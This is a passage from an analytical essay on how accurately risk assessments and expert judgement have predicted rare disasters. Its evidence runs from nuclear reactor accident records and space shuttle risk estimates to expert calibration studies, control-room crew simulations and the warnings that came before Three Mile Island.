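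Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes the study look much worse. Three cores did melt, so the count is correct as a tally of reactors lost. But the Poisson formula assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three. Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* treats the independence of accidents at one site as a problem that any such analysis has to settle first. The middle row of the table therefore exaggerates the evidence against the estimates. It does point to a gap in them, because analysts normally assessed one reactor at a time.

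The bottom row comes from a wider list of accidents. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on military and civil accidents, counts 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one every 1,300, and puts this rate at 10 to 100 times the calculated rates. Lists of this length include Fermi 1 and other early reactors, some cooled by gas or liquid sodium. Rasmussen's team had excluded such reactors, so the 11 melts don't refute their estimate for American water-cooled plants. The melts do help show how often a young technology fails while its builders are still learning.

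Downer and Ramana (2020) are harsher. In *Empires built on sand*, they concede that the numbers depend on how one counts Fukushima but call them damning even on conservative assumptions. They rely on Raju (2016), who used Bayesian methods in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record. Raju concluded that the record rules out the predictions at a very high confidence level, and that no reasonable allowance for improving safety standards or regional differences would reconcile the two.

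Whether that is right depends on which prediction is being tested. Downer and Ramana say that claims of more than a million reactor-years between failures are now common. They cite the French manufacturer Areva, which told a British regulator that core damage in its new EPR design would occur once in 1.6 million years. If the world's reactors had melted down at a rate of once per million reactor-years, the chance of three core melts by now would be about one in 650,000. The record is therefore more than enough to reject any such claim about past reactors. It is much more consistent with the 1975 estimate, and it doesn't directly test the EPR, which has little operating history.

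There is also a theoretical reason to expect estimates to be too low. Analysts estimate how often unprotected faults occur by multiplying the frequency of initial faults by the fraction of time the safeguards are down. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, point out that this works only if faults are no more likely when the safeguards are down. Suppose a plant has one fault a year and its safeguards are down 1 per cent of the time. This method gives one unprotected fault in 100 years. If faults are five times as likely during that 1 per cent, perhaps because maintenance both disables safeguards and causes faults, the true figure is nearly one in 20 years.

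Wortman and colleagues conclude that the bias always makes plants look safer than they are, and that regulators should stop using the number. The first claim is too strong, because an operator who avoids risky work while a backup pump is disassembled would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

### Losses with a heavy tail

Three accidents are too few to support much statistical analysis, so some researchers have added smaller ones. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used a database of 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy researcher, compiled it from archives, newspapers and press reports, including any event that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage.

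Sornette and colleagues found that the losses followed a power law, in which the chance that an event costs at least *S* is proportional to 1/S^0.7, so events ten times as costly are only about five times as rare. In risk assessments, including Rasmussen's, the probability falls much faster as the cost rises. For events costing more than a billion dollars, Sornette and colleagues estimated that the assessments understate the probability by a factor of about 100.

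They explain the pattern with a simple model in which an accident meets a series of barriers, and at each one either stops or continues and multiplies the damage. If the accident had a one in five chance of passing each barrier, and each pass made the damage ten times worse, the damage would follow a power law with the exponent they observed. An analyst using fault trees has to find each path through the barriers separately and may miss the few that lead to the largest losses.

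The factor of 100 should be discounted somewhat, because the database covers many kinds of nuclear facility and includes lost production, whereas Rasmussen's curve describes 100 water-cooled power reactors. Releases of radioactivity allow a cleaner comparison, and they too have been more frequent than estimated. The typical estimate in assessments is no more than one large early release per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about 0.2 would be expected by 2026, but there have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of two or more would be about 2 per cent. If Chernobyl is excluded because it had no containment building, the chance of at least one is 19 per cent.

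Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, 2015) compiled a larger set of 174 events from 1946 to 2014 and priced each death at $6 million. They divided the number of accidents each year that cost at least $20 million by the number of reactors running. This rate fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl, to two or three accidents per 1,000 reactors a year.

After about 1980 the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents cost more. The costs of large accidents in this period followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. When the exponent is below one, the theoretical average is infinite and the largest accident dominates the total. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of all the damage in the data. The "dragon kings" of the paper's title are accidents even larger than the power law predicts.

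On the smaller dataset, Sornette and colleagues had found no significant change in the distribution between periods, so the evidence for a shift around 1980 may be weaker than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues themselves suggest that the industry reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median without any improvement in safety. Both studies agree that accidents became rarer and that the worst ones did not become relatively less likely. Someone who judged safety by the number of incidents would have seen steady progress until Fukushima.

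Wheatley and colleagues also forecast even odds of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, one like Chernobyl within 27 and one like Fukushima within 50. More than 11 years later, no reactor accident has come close to the cost of Three Mile Island. At the rate they forecast, the chance of going this long without such an accident was about 45 per cent, so the record neither confirms the forecast nor gives much reason to doubt it.

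Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, reconstructed a list of accidents from the literature and calculated how often a sample of five random years would contain one. The result was 14 per cent for a major accident, at level 7 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, and 67 per cent for any accident at level 4 or above. These frequencies cover the whole world, so they can help a government decide whether to prepare for an accident somewhere, but they don't test any plant's risk assessment. Ha-Duong and Journé warn that the definition of an accident is fuzzy. The scale is also a problem, because it ends at 7 and Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima's damage would put it between levels 10 and 11.

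### Objections to pooling the reactors

All these studies pool reactors of different designs, countries and decades. Some nuclear experts reply that each reactor is unique, so an average over the fleet describes none of them. They add that the industry learns from accidents, so the fleet has changed since each one. A loss of control in an experimental reactor in Idaho led to a rule that a reactor's own physics must damp any rise in power. The Windscale fire encouraged designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the public.

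Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same difficulty with every client who learns from a mishap, and insurers still find stable patterns. That argument is reasonable for the fleet as a whole, but it is less helpful for decisions about one plant, since the accident rate in the Wheatley data differs by up to a factor of three between regions.

Specialists in risk assessment also object that critics ignore the limits of scope. Many assessments cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, so nobody should expect them to match a record that includes tsunamis. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that these estimates do not give the plant's total risk, though officials and the public have often assumed that they do.

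The best defence of the 1975 study is Budnitz's view that its frequencies were roughly right, though this applies more to the individual accident sequences than to the total. Many of the failures in those sequences, such as failed pumps and lost power lines, are common enough to count, and analysts have been able to check them against decades of operation. A German study of the Biblis plant reached similar results with similar techniques. So did the NRC's 1990 reassessment of five American plants, which used 15 years of new data and found the plants somewhat safer than the 1975 study had.

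This agreement is good evidence about the parts analysts can observe, but much weaker evidence about what they all left out, because the later teams used essentially the same method.

### Davis-Besse

Near misses can fill some of the gap between common faults and rare disasters. The most informative one for risk estimates happened at Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the NRC let the plant run a few weeks past the date by which it had wanted operators to check for cracked nozzles on top of the reactor vessel. NRC staff judged that this added about five in a million to the probability of core damage.

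When workers inspected the vessel in early 2002, they found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC later estimated the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000, or 1,200 times the first estimate. The two estimates may cover slightly different periods of operation, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

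At Rasmussen's average rate, a reactor would take 120 years to accumulate a risk of six in 1,000. A count of core melts leaves out Davis-Besse, because the lining held. The six-in-1,000 figure is also a calculation, and nobody can observe how close the plant came to a melt. Still, the analysts who produced it knew about the hole, unlike those behind Rasmussen's rate.

### Shuttle estimates from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000

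In 135 flights, NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. This is still a short record, but the predicted risks were so much higher than a reactor's that we can use it to distinguish between some of the predictions.

After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated it, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought the loss of a shuttle was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

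The managers' reasoning was partly circular. A NASA safety document argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The range safety officer had instead looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets, two of which were used to launch each shuttle. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of such rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring a mature rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

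Feynman found the same spread in estimates for the main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, and the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. The estimates were more optimistic higher up the hierarchy, though the managers presumably had no information the engineers lacked.

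Accounts of the official figure differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, gave it as 1 in 10,000. The same article reports that a study done just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. Benjamin and colleagues list further estimates, which the table compares with the record of the 135 flights.

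| Estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.14 to 0.01 | 0.8% to 0.009% |
| Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |
| NASA engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| NASA's first in-house PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
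| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
| NASA's PRA, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 | 47% |

Two losses in 135 shuttle flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The managers' figure and both ends of the 1982 range fall outside those limits. The engineers' estimate falls within them, as does that of R. K. Weatherwax, an outside analyst who took the 1982 approach and added more data on past failures, so the flight record can't show which of the two was more accurate.

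In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues at NASA estimated the risk of losing the shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. An earlier version of their model had given 1 in 67. They wrote that the result agreed closely with the flight history, which was then two losses in 129 flights. But they built the model after both accidents and used what investigators had learned from them. The model also described the shuttle as it flew in 2009, after two rounds of safety improvements, while the flight history covered every version since 1981.

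Estimates of risk can also be far too high, as they were for Apollo. Jones (2021) recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA assessed the programme's chance of success at less than 5 per cent. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the calculations. Crews then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts.

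The estimate may simply have been bad. Jones thinks awareness of the danger, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, made everyone work harder on safety. If so, the warning helped prevent what it predicted, and comparing predictions with outcomes would unfairly count it as a failure. Jones also argues that giving up the calculations led NASA to choose a riskier shuttle design with no crew escape system.

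### The first 25 flights in hindsight

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used its model to estimate what the risk of disaster had been at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), citing *Florida Today*, reports a risk of 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with the loss of Challenger. By 2011 the risk had fallen to 1 in 90.

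If these odds are right, NASA was lucky. The chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident without a loss was (8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15, or about 7 per cent. The expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 2.6, but only one shuttle was lost. The chance of losing no more than one was about 25 per cent, so luck could explain the record.

Hindsight also distorts these estimates. Analysts who know that a seal failed and that foam broke a wing will give both events a high probability, but nothing similar prompts them to raise the probability of dangers that never materialised. A model like this one is probably better at ranking the stages of the programme by risk than at estimating the risk of the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues use the same retrospective work to put that risk at 1 in 12.

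In 1983 Weatherwax used the records of earlier rockets to estimate the shuttle's real risk to within a factor of four, and the range safety officer's estimate of 1 in 25 was closer still. NASA's managers preferred a number with no data behind it. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Nobody could have known it exactly, but the information for a rough estimate existed.

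The retrospective study, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), also suggests that flying a machine does not by itself make it safer. It found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes. The risk fell in steps, chiefly after the two accidents, and could also rise. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, more debris struck the orbiter and the calculated risk went up by about 80 per cent.

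### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk a good assessment would still miss. They call this "unknown and underappreciated" risk, which covers dangers nobody has thought of and dangers people know about but rate too low. Both shuttle accidents belong to the second group. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter.

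They ran the retrospective model twice. The first run included everything learned from the accidents. In the second, they set the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage to the low values of the mature shuttle, as if the accidents had not exposed these risks. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. By the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

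If the real risk before Challenger was about 1 in 10, a thorough assessment would have given about 1 in 50, which is too low by a factor of five. NASA managers' estimate was too low by a factor of 10,000. Deciding not to use the method therefore led to a far larger error than its blind spots would have. The 1 in 50 figure calls for some caution, however, because it comes from a model that had the benefit of 30 years of flights.

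Benjamin and colleagues estimate that when the Reactor Safety Study came out, the true risk from reactors was between four and ten times the calculated risk. The lower figure is based on the world record to 2012, and the higher one on only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They argue that only Fukushima came from a known risk. Counting only that accident gives a rate of one in 15,000 reactor-years, close to what Rasmussen's team had calculated in the study.

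This defence of the estimate is weak, because Rasmussen's team offered their figure as the total frequency of core melts, and any forecast improves if the accidents the forecaster did not expect are removed. A single case also can't confirm a rate. The argument still gives some reason to think that the study's calculations were reasonable for the faults it included, and that most of the error came from what it left out.

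Across 19 rocket launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, about 28 per cent of early launches failed, compared with 7 per cent over the long run. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was three times the known risk. For Delta there was almost no difference, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known risk from later flights.

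They estimate that the total risk typically halves after about 40 flights, as engineers fix each fault that appears. Hamlin's history of the shuttle, in which risk changed in steps, fits this smooth curve badly. Either way, the process depends on failures, which are acceptable in an unmanned rocket programme but not in the nuclear industry.

They recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of an accident. Project managers routinely hold money in reserve for costs they can't foresee, but agencies compare the calculated risk directly with the acceptable limit, as though the calculation included every source of risk. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel made the same complaint in 2014. The margin should be larger where a design is new or complex, or where the schedule is tight. For a new system, a factor of three to ten would fit most of the cases they examined, though many of these came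 from programmes with a history of failures, which tends to make the factor too large.

### How long a clean record would have to be

A few accidents are enough to refute a very low estimate of the accident rate, but confirming such an estimate takes far longer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below some figure, an industry must run without an accident for about three times the average interval between accidents at that rate. If the true rate were that high, the chance of seeing no accidents in that time would be e^−3, or about 5 per cent. Showing that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years would therefore take about 60,000 reactor-years without one, which the world's 415 or so reactors would need about 145 years to accumulate.

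The same fleet would need more than 7,000 years to test a claim of one in a million, and neither the machines nor the people who run them could change during that time. Anyone who states such a number today is therefore relying on the model, which outsiders can check only by examining its assumptions, component failure data, and near misses such as Davis-Besse.

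## Controlled tests of expert judgement and risk methods

Core melts are too rare to test how well reactor analysts predict them. Researchers have instead asked experts for estimates that could soon be checked, such as how much earth an embankment will bear or how often a control room crew will fail at a task. Doing well on these tests doesn't prove that someone can judge odds of one in 20,000, because the failures involved are far more common than a core melt. A poor result is stronger evidence, since it would be odd for experts to do better on events they never see.

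### The embankment north of Boston

In 1974 engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) piled earth onto an embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Seven acknowledged experts in soil engineering had each predicted how much extra fill this would take and given a range they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian retells them in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (2007).

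The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of new fill. The experts' average estimate was 15.6 feet, 17 per cent too low. Christian calls this a good estimate, because stability depends on the total height. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, a report on the same site, the embankment was 40 feet high before the new fill was added, so the total height implied by the average estimate was only about 5 per cent too low.

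None of the seven ranges contained the right answer. If each range had a 50% chance of containing it, and the experts' errors were independent, this would happen once in 128 trials. But the errors may not have been independent, because one unexpected property of the clay could have misled all seven experts. The test is strong evidence that these experts were overconfident about this embankment, and weaker evidence that engineers in general are overconfident.

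The experts also gave minimum and maximum values, but only three of these ranges contained the answer. Some were no wider than the same expert's 50 per cent range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that engineers mean such different things by "minimum" and "maximum" that the words are useless without a probability.

Twenty-six members of the audience also made predictions, with much less time to prepare. Sixteen of their ranges (62 per cent) contained the answer, which is close to what good calibration would produce. Christian does not know why they did better. They may have given wider ranges because they were aware of knowing less.

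Soil engineers seldom get this kind of test. *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, by Van and Barends, reviewed a set of conference papers on monitoring, almost all of which compared measurements with calculations made afterwards. The engineers were satisfied if the two agreed to within 10 to 50 per cent. People who mostly explain results after the event get little practice at judging how wrong a forecast might be.

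### Seed questions

An expert's wrong prediction about a single embankment could reflect poor judgement or bad luck. In the late 1980s the risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model, which scores each expert on a series of questions. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

Experts answer the client's questions mixed with "seed" questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. General-knowledge questions don't work as seeds, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict how well they judge their own subject. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answer.

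The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On ten seed questions, such an expert should expect one true answer to fall outside the range. The chance of three or more doing so is 7 per cent, of four or more 1 per cent, and of five or more 0.2 per cent. The full score also counts how often the truth falls above and below the middle estimates.

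Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the information score measures how narrow the ranges are. Analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight in the combined estimate. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Experts below a calibration cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined estimate the best score.

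Rothlisberger and colleagues used the method in 2012 to estimate the damage that invasive species from ships had done in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006. The table shows four of the nine experts, with information scores calculated from the published products.

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
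|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.27 | 0.124 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 0.70 | 0.068 | 35% |
| Expert 5 | 0.0007 | 1.1 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.9 | 0.000000005 | 0 |
| All nine, equally weighted | 0.044 | 0.31 | 0.014 | |
| Weighted by score | 0.928 | 0.26 | 0.240 | |

Expert 6's weight is 0.124 divided by the sum of 0.124 and 0.068, or 65 per cent. Expert 9 gave the narrowest ranges on the panel and was the worst calibrated. Seven of the nine experts got no weight, though all had strong credentials. The weighted combination looks excellent, but the analysts scored it on the same 13 questions they had used to set the weights.

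### How 516 experts scored

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports on 49 studies since 2006, on subjects including volcanoes, airport safety, flight crew errors and the spread of disease. Of the 516 experts, 383 had a calibration score below 5 per cent. If all had been well calibrated, about 26 would have scored that low. In the first 33 of these studies, about a third of the experts scored below one in 10,000.

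These scores measure how strong the evidence is that an expert is miscalibrated, not how large the miscalibration is. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the true value on six of ten questions scores about 1 per cent and fails the test, but may still know a great deal about the subject.

Most panels included at least one or two well calibrated experts, but they were hard to identify without a test. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels whose members rated one another's expertise. The ratings tracked years of experience and publication records but did not predict the members' scores. A regulator that chooses its advisers by reputation may therefore miss the well calibrated experts.

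Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain why some experts beat others on ten or so questions. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If luck were the whole explanation, the real panel's average calibration score should have landed in the top 5 per cent of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so at least some of the difference between experts is lasting.

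Groups did better than individuals in the same data. In the first 33 studies, nearly three-quarters of the individual experts scored below 5 per cent, but the equally weighted combination of the whole panel did so only once. This works only if analysts average the experts' probabilities and not the ends of their ranges. When they averaged the ends, 18 of the 33 combinations failed the test. Suppose one expert is confident that a value lies between 10 and 20, and another that it lies between 80 and 90. Averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which neither believes. Averaging the probabilities gives a range from about 10 to 90, which reflects their disagreement.

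### Weighting on questions held back

Researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the client's questions, because clients ask about things nobody can measure. They later obtained the true values in only two of the 45 studies completed by 2006. Cooke and his colleagues therefore use about 80 per cent of the seed questions to set the experts' weights and score the result on the rest, repeating this for every possible split.

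*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that weighting experts by their scores beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger set it did so in 42 of 49, far too many to be chance. The combined score was typically about 60 per cent higher with score-based weights.

The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, the weighted combinations were slightly worse calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. That trade-off may be acceptable for a cost estimate, but someone setting a safety limit has more to lose from a range that misses the truth and could reasonably prefer equal weights.

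Other researchers have found less benefit. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, reset the weights, and tested the result on the missing question. Weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. Cooke objects that this procedure is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they should get equal weights, and the combination gives heads a 50 per cent chance. If we remove one tail, the remaining evidence favours the first expert by four to one. The combination then gives tails only a 32 per cent chance, but the removed toss used to test it was a tail.

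The objection is sound, and weighting probably helps a little. But the inventor of the method has produced much of the evidence for it, and the test sets are often only two questions long. No practical number of seed questions could test estimates of the very small probabilities that matter most in reactor safety.

### Several teams, one system

A risk assessment combines thousands of such judgements with a model, so two competent teams may get different answers for the same plant. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began asking teams to analyse the same problem separately. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four of these exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and accident sequences. In *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams assessed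 the backup feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that 15 teams from 11 countries took part in the exercise on human error.

Exercises like these compare the teams only with one another. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* describes a later project, based at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, that compared teams' predictions with what real operators did.

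### Predicting what control room crews will do

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that operators will fail at a task, such as starting a pump in time. In the Halden study, 13 teams of analysts used various established methods to predict how 14 crews of licensed operators would perform. The crews did not know what faults to expect, and the staff who assessed them had not seen the predictions. The NRC published the overall findings in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

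The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a standard and a harder version. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. The crews had little trouble with the standard version. In the harder version, the radiation readings that normally identify the leak had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not complete the task.

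In the other accident, the steam generators lost their supply of water. Once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12 per cent, the crew had to cool the core directly by pumping in water and opening relief valves. In the harder version, two of the three gauges stuck a little above 12 per cent while the generators emptied, so a crew that followed the written rule literally would never have started the direct cooling.

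*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) compares the teams' predictions with how the crews performed. For a typical task in the broken-tube accident, the failure probabilities the teams predicted differed by a factor of 30 to 100, even after leaving out the highest and lowest. For the loss of water, they differed by a factor of about ten. If a core melt sequence depends on one operator action, a 30-fold disagreement about how likely that action is to fail makes estimates of the sequence's probability differ 30-fold as well.

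The teams made their worst errors on the hardest tasks. Many gave failure probabilities well below what the crews' results implied, often for one of two reasons. Some assumed that emergency procedures would lead everyone along the same path, so they did not analyse how the crew would work out what was wrong. Others described the difficulty correctly but did not account for it in their probability estimates.

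Some predictions were also too pessimistic. Every crew that missed the study's deadline for starting emergency cooling still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most teams had followed the usual practice of assuming that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again, and they overestimated the chance of failure at this second opportunity. No method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic. Regulators often treat the estimates from such methods as a safe upper limit, and the NRC warned them against doing so with any of these methods.

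The teams had worked from the same detailed descriptions of each accident and the same strict definitions of failure, so differences in data or scope could not explain most of the spread. A smaller study in the United States, with four crews, helps to explain it because two or three teams applied each method. For the easiest task, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. Two of the three teams using one method left out the crew's chances to notice and correct a mistake, while the third included them. Another unusual estimate, for a different task, came from a team that had misunderstood the definition of failure. Much of the disagreement therefore came from modelling choices that a method leaves to its user.

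These studies provide little evidence about how well analysts estimate small probabilities. If none of 14 crews fails at a task, the true failure rate could still be anything up to about 19 per cent. The tests also used harder faults and tighter deadlines than most situations in a real risk assessment. The studies support the conclusion that analysts underestimate the chance of failure when instruments mislead the crew, as happened at Three Mile Island, but they don't justify a general correction factor for human error.

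### Regular environments and prompt feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, proposes two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions.

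The embankment experts met only the first condition. Clay follows physical laws, but engineers design embankments to stand, so they rarely see one fail, and even more rarely after writing down a prediction. This fits the finding that their average prediction was good but their ranges were far too narrow. Analysts of human error get even less feedback, because nobody tells them whether a failure probability of one in 1,000 was correct.

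The simulator crews fit the conditions well. In routine training, operators practise accidents like the standard broken tube and find out at once how they did, and the crews handled that accident with little trouble. When readings were false or missing, the familiar cues were no longer reliable, and many crews failed.

Feedback may also have helped the analysts. They predicted the loss-of-water results after seeing and discussing how the crews handled the broken tube, and their estimates were closer together than the first time. Liao and colleagues caution that the later tasks were also more alike, which could have had the same effect.

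The conditions can't explain everything in Cooke's data. Experts on the same panel work in the same field and presumably get similar feedback, yet the best and worst calibration scores on a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. We may be able to use the conditions to identify fields to be wary of, but we still need to test individual experts to decide whom to believe.

Politics is the standard example of a field that meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over many years, most of whom had never had to track their accuracy. He reported in 2005 that, on average, they did worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project won a five-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It started with more than 3,000 volunteers and selected a small group of "superforecasters" based on their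 results. Researchers can evidently identify good judges by scoring their forecasts, even in a field with poor feedback, as long as the answers arrive soon enough.

### Wider ranges and rankings

If experts' ranges are usually too narrow, one remedy is to widen them by a fixed proportion. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, suggests writing down the range that comes naturally and then widening it by half. The figure comes from a 1969 experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, in which people's 50 per cent ranges contained the truth only a third of the time. For a bell-shaped distribution, raising that share from 33 to 50 per cent means multiplying the width by about 1.5. However, experts who have heard this advice may already have widened their ranges.

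The blogger tried this on the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. The natural range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, and stretching it on a logarithmic scale gave about 13,000 to 150,000. The answer was 89,214, so the natural range was already wide enough. One correspondent, Jon Baron, replied that the problem is psychological and that no mathematical fix will work consistently.

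The evidence from engineering supports him. Stretching every range by half would have made the embankment audience's ranges too wide, since they were already about right. The electricity industry's own review estimated that the Reactor Safety Study's error bars were 13 times too small, and if so, stretching them by half would have barely corrected them. Cooke's approach of testing each expert is slower and more expensive, but it does not assume that everyone is overconfident by the same amount.

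Another defence of experts is that many decisions need only a ranking. A plant manager with money for one training course needs to know which task is most likely to go wrong, not whether it fails one time in ten or one in 100. The Reactor Safety Study's most useful result, that small leaks were a greater danger than large pipe breaks, was a ranking.

The simulator studies partly support this defence. Most teams gave the two hardest broken-tube tasks clearly higher failure probabilities than the rest, and in the American study every team identified the easiest task. But the Halden teams could hardly tell the five easiest broken-tube tasks apart. For the loss of water, they tended to rate the crews' second chance as riskier than the first, when the first was actually riskier. An analyst's list of the worst few problems is therefore more trustworthy than the order of the items below them. A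 ranking is less useful to a regulator who must decide whether a plant meets a limit of one core melt in 10,000 years, because that decision depends on the absolute number.

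## Warnings before Three Mile Island, Challenger, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Experts may be poor at estimating the probability of rare disasters, but engineers had warned in writing of much of what went wrong in four of the best-known ones. The official inquiries show how far each warning got. The people who received these warnings did not know which would come true, so it matters how strong the evidence was at the time and what acting on it would have required.

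### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. The Three Mile Island accident began in a very similar way. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both plants.

The valve was on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge whether the reactor had enough water. But with the valve stuck open, the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and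 the incident had no serious consequences.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the reactor manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both investigated an earlier reactor incident, but neither told the companies running similar reactors what the operators should have done.

Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox wanted the company to warn its customers. Joseph Kelly wrote to colleagues in November 1977 suggesting clearer instructions for customers. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. He proposed that operators leave the emergency pumps running until they knew the water was well below its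 boiling point.

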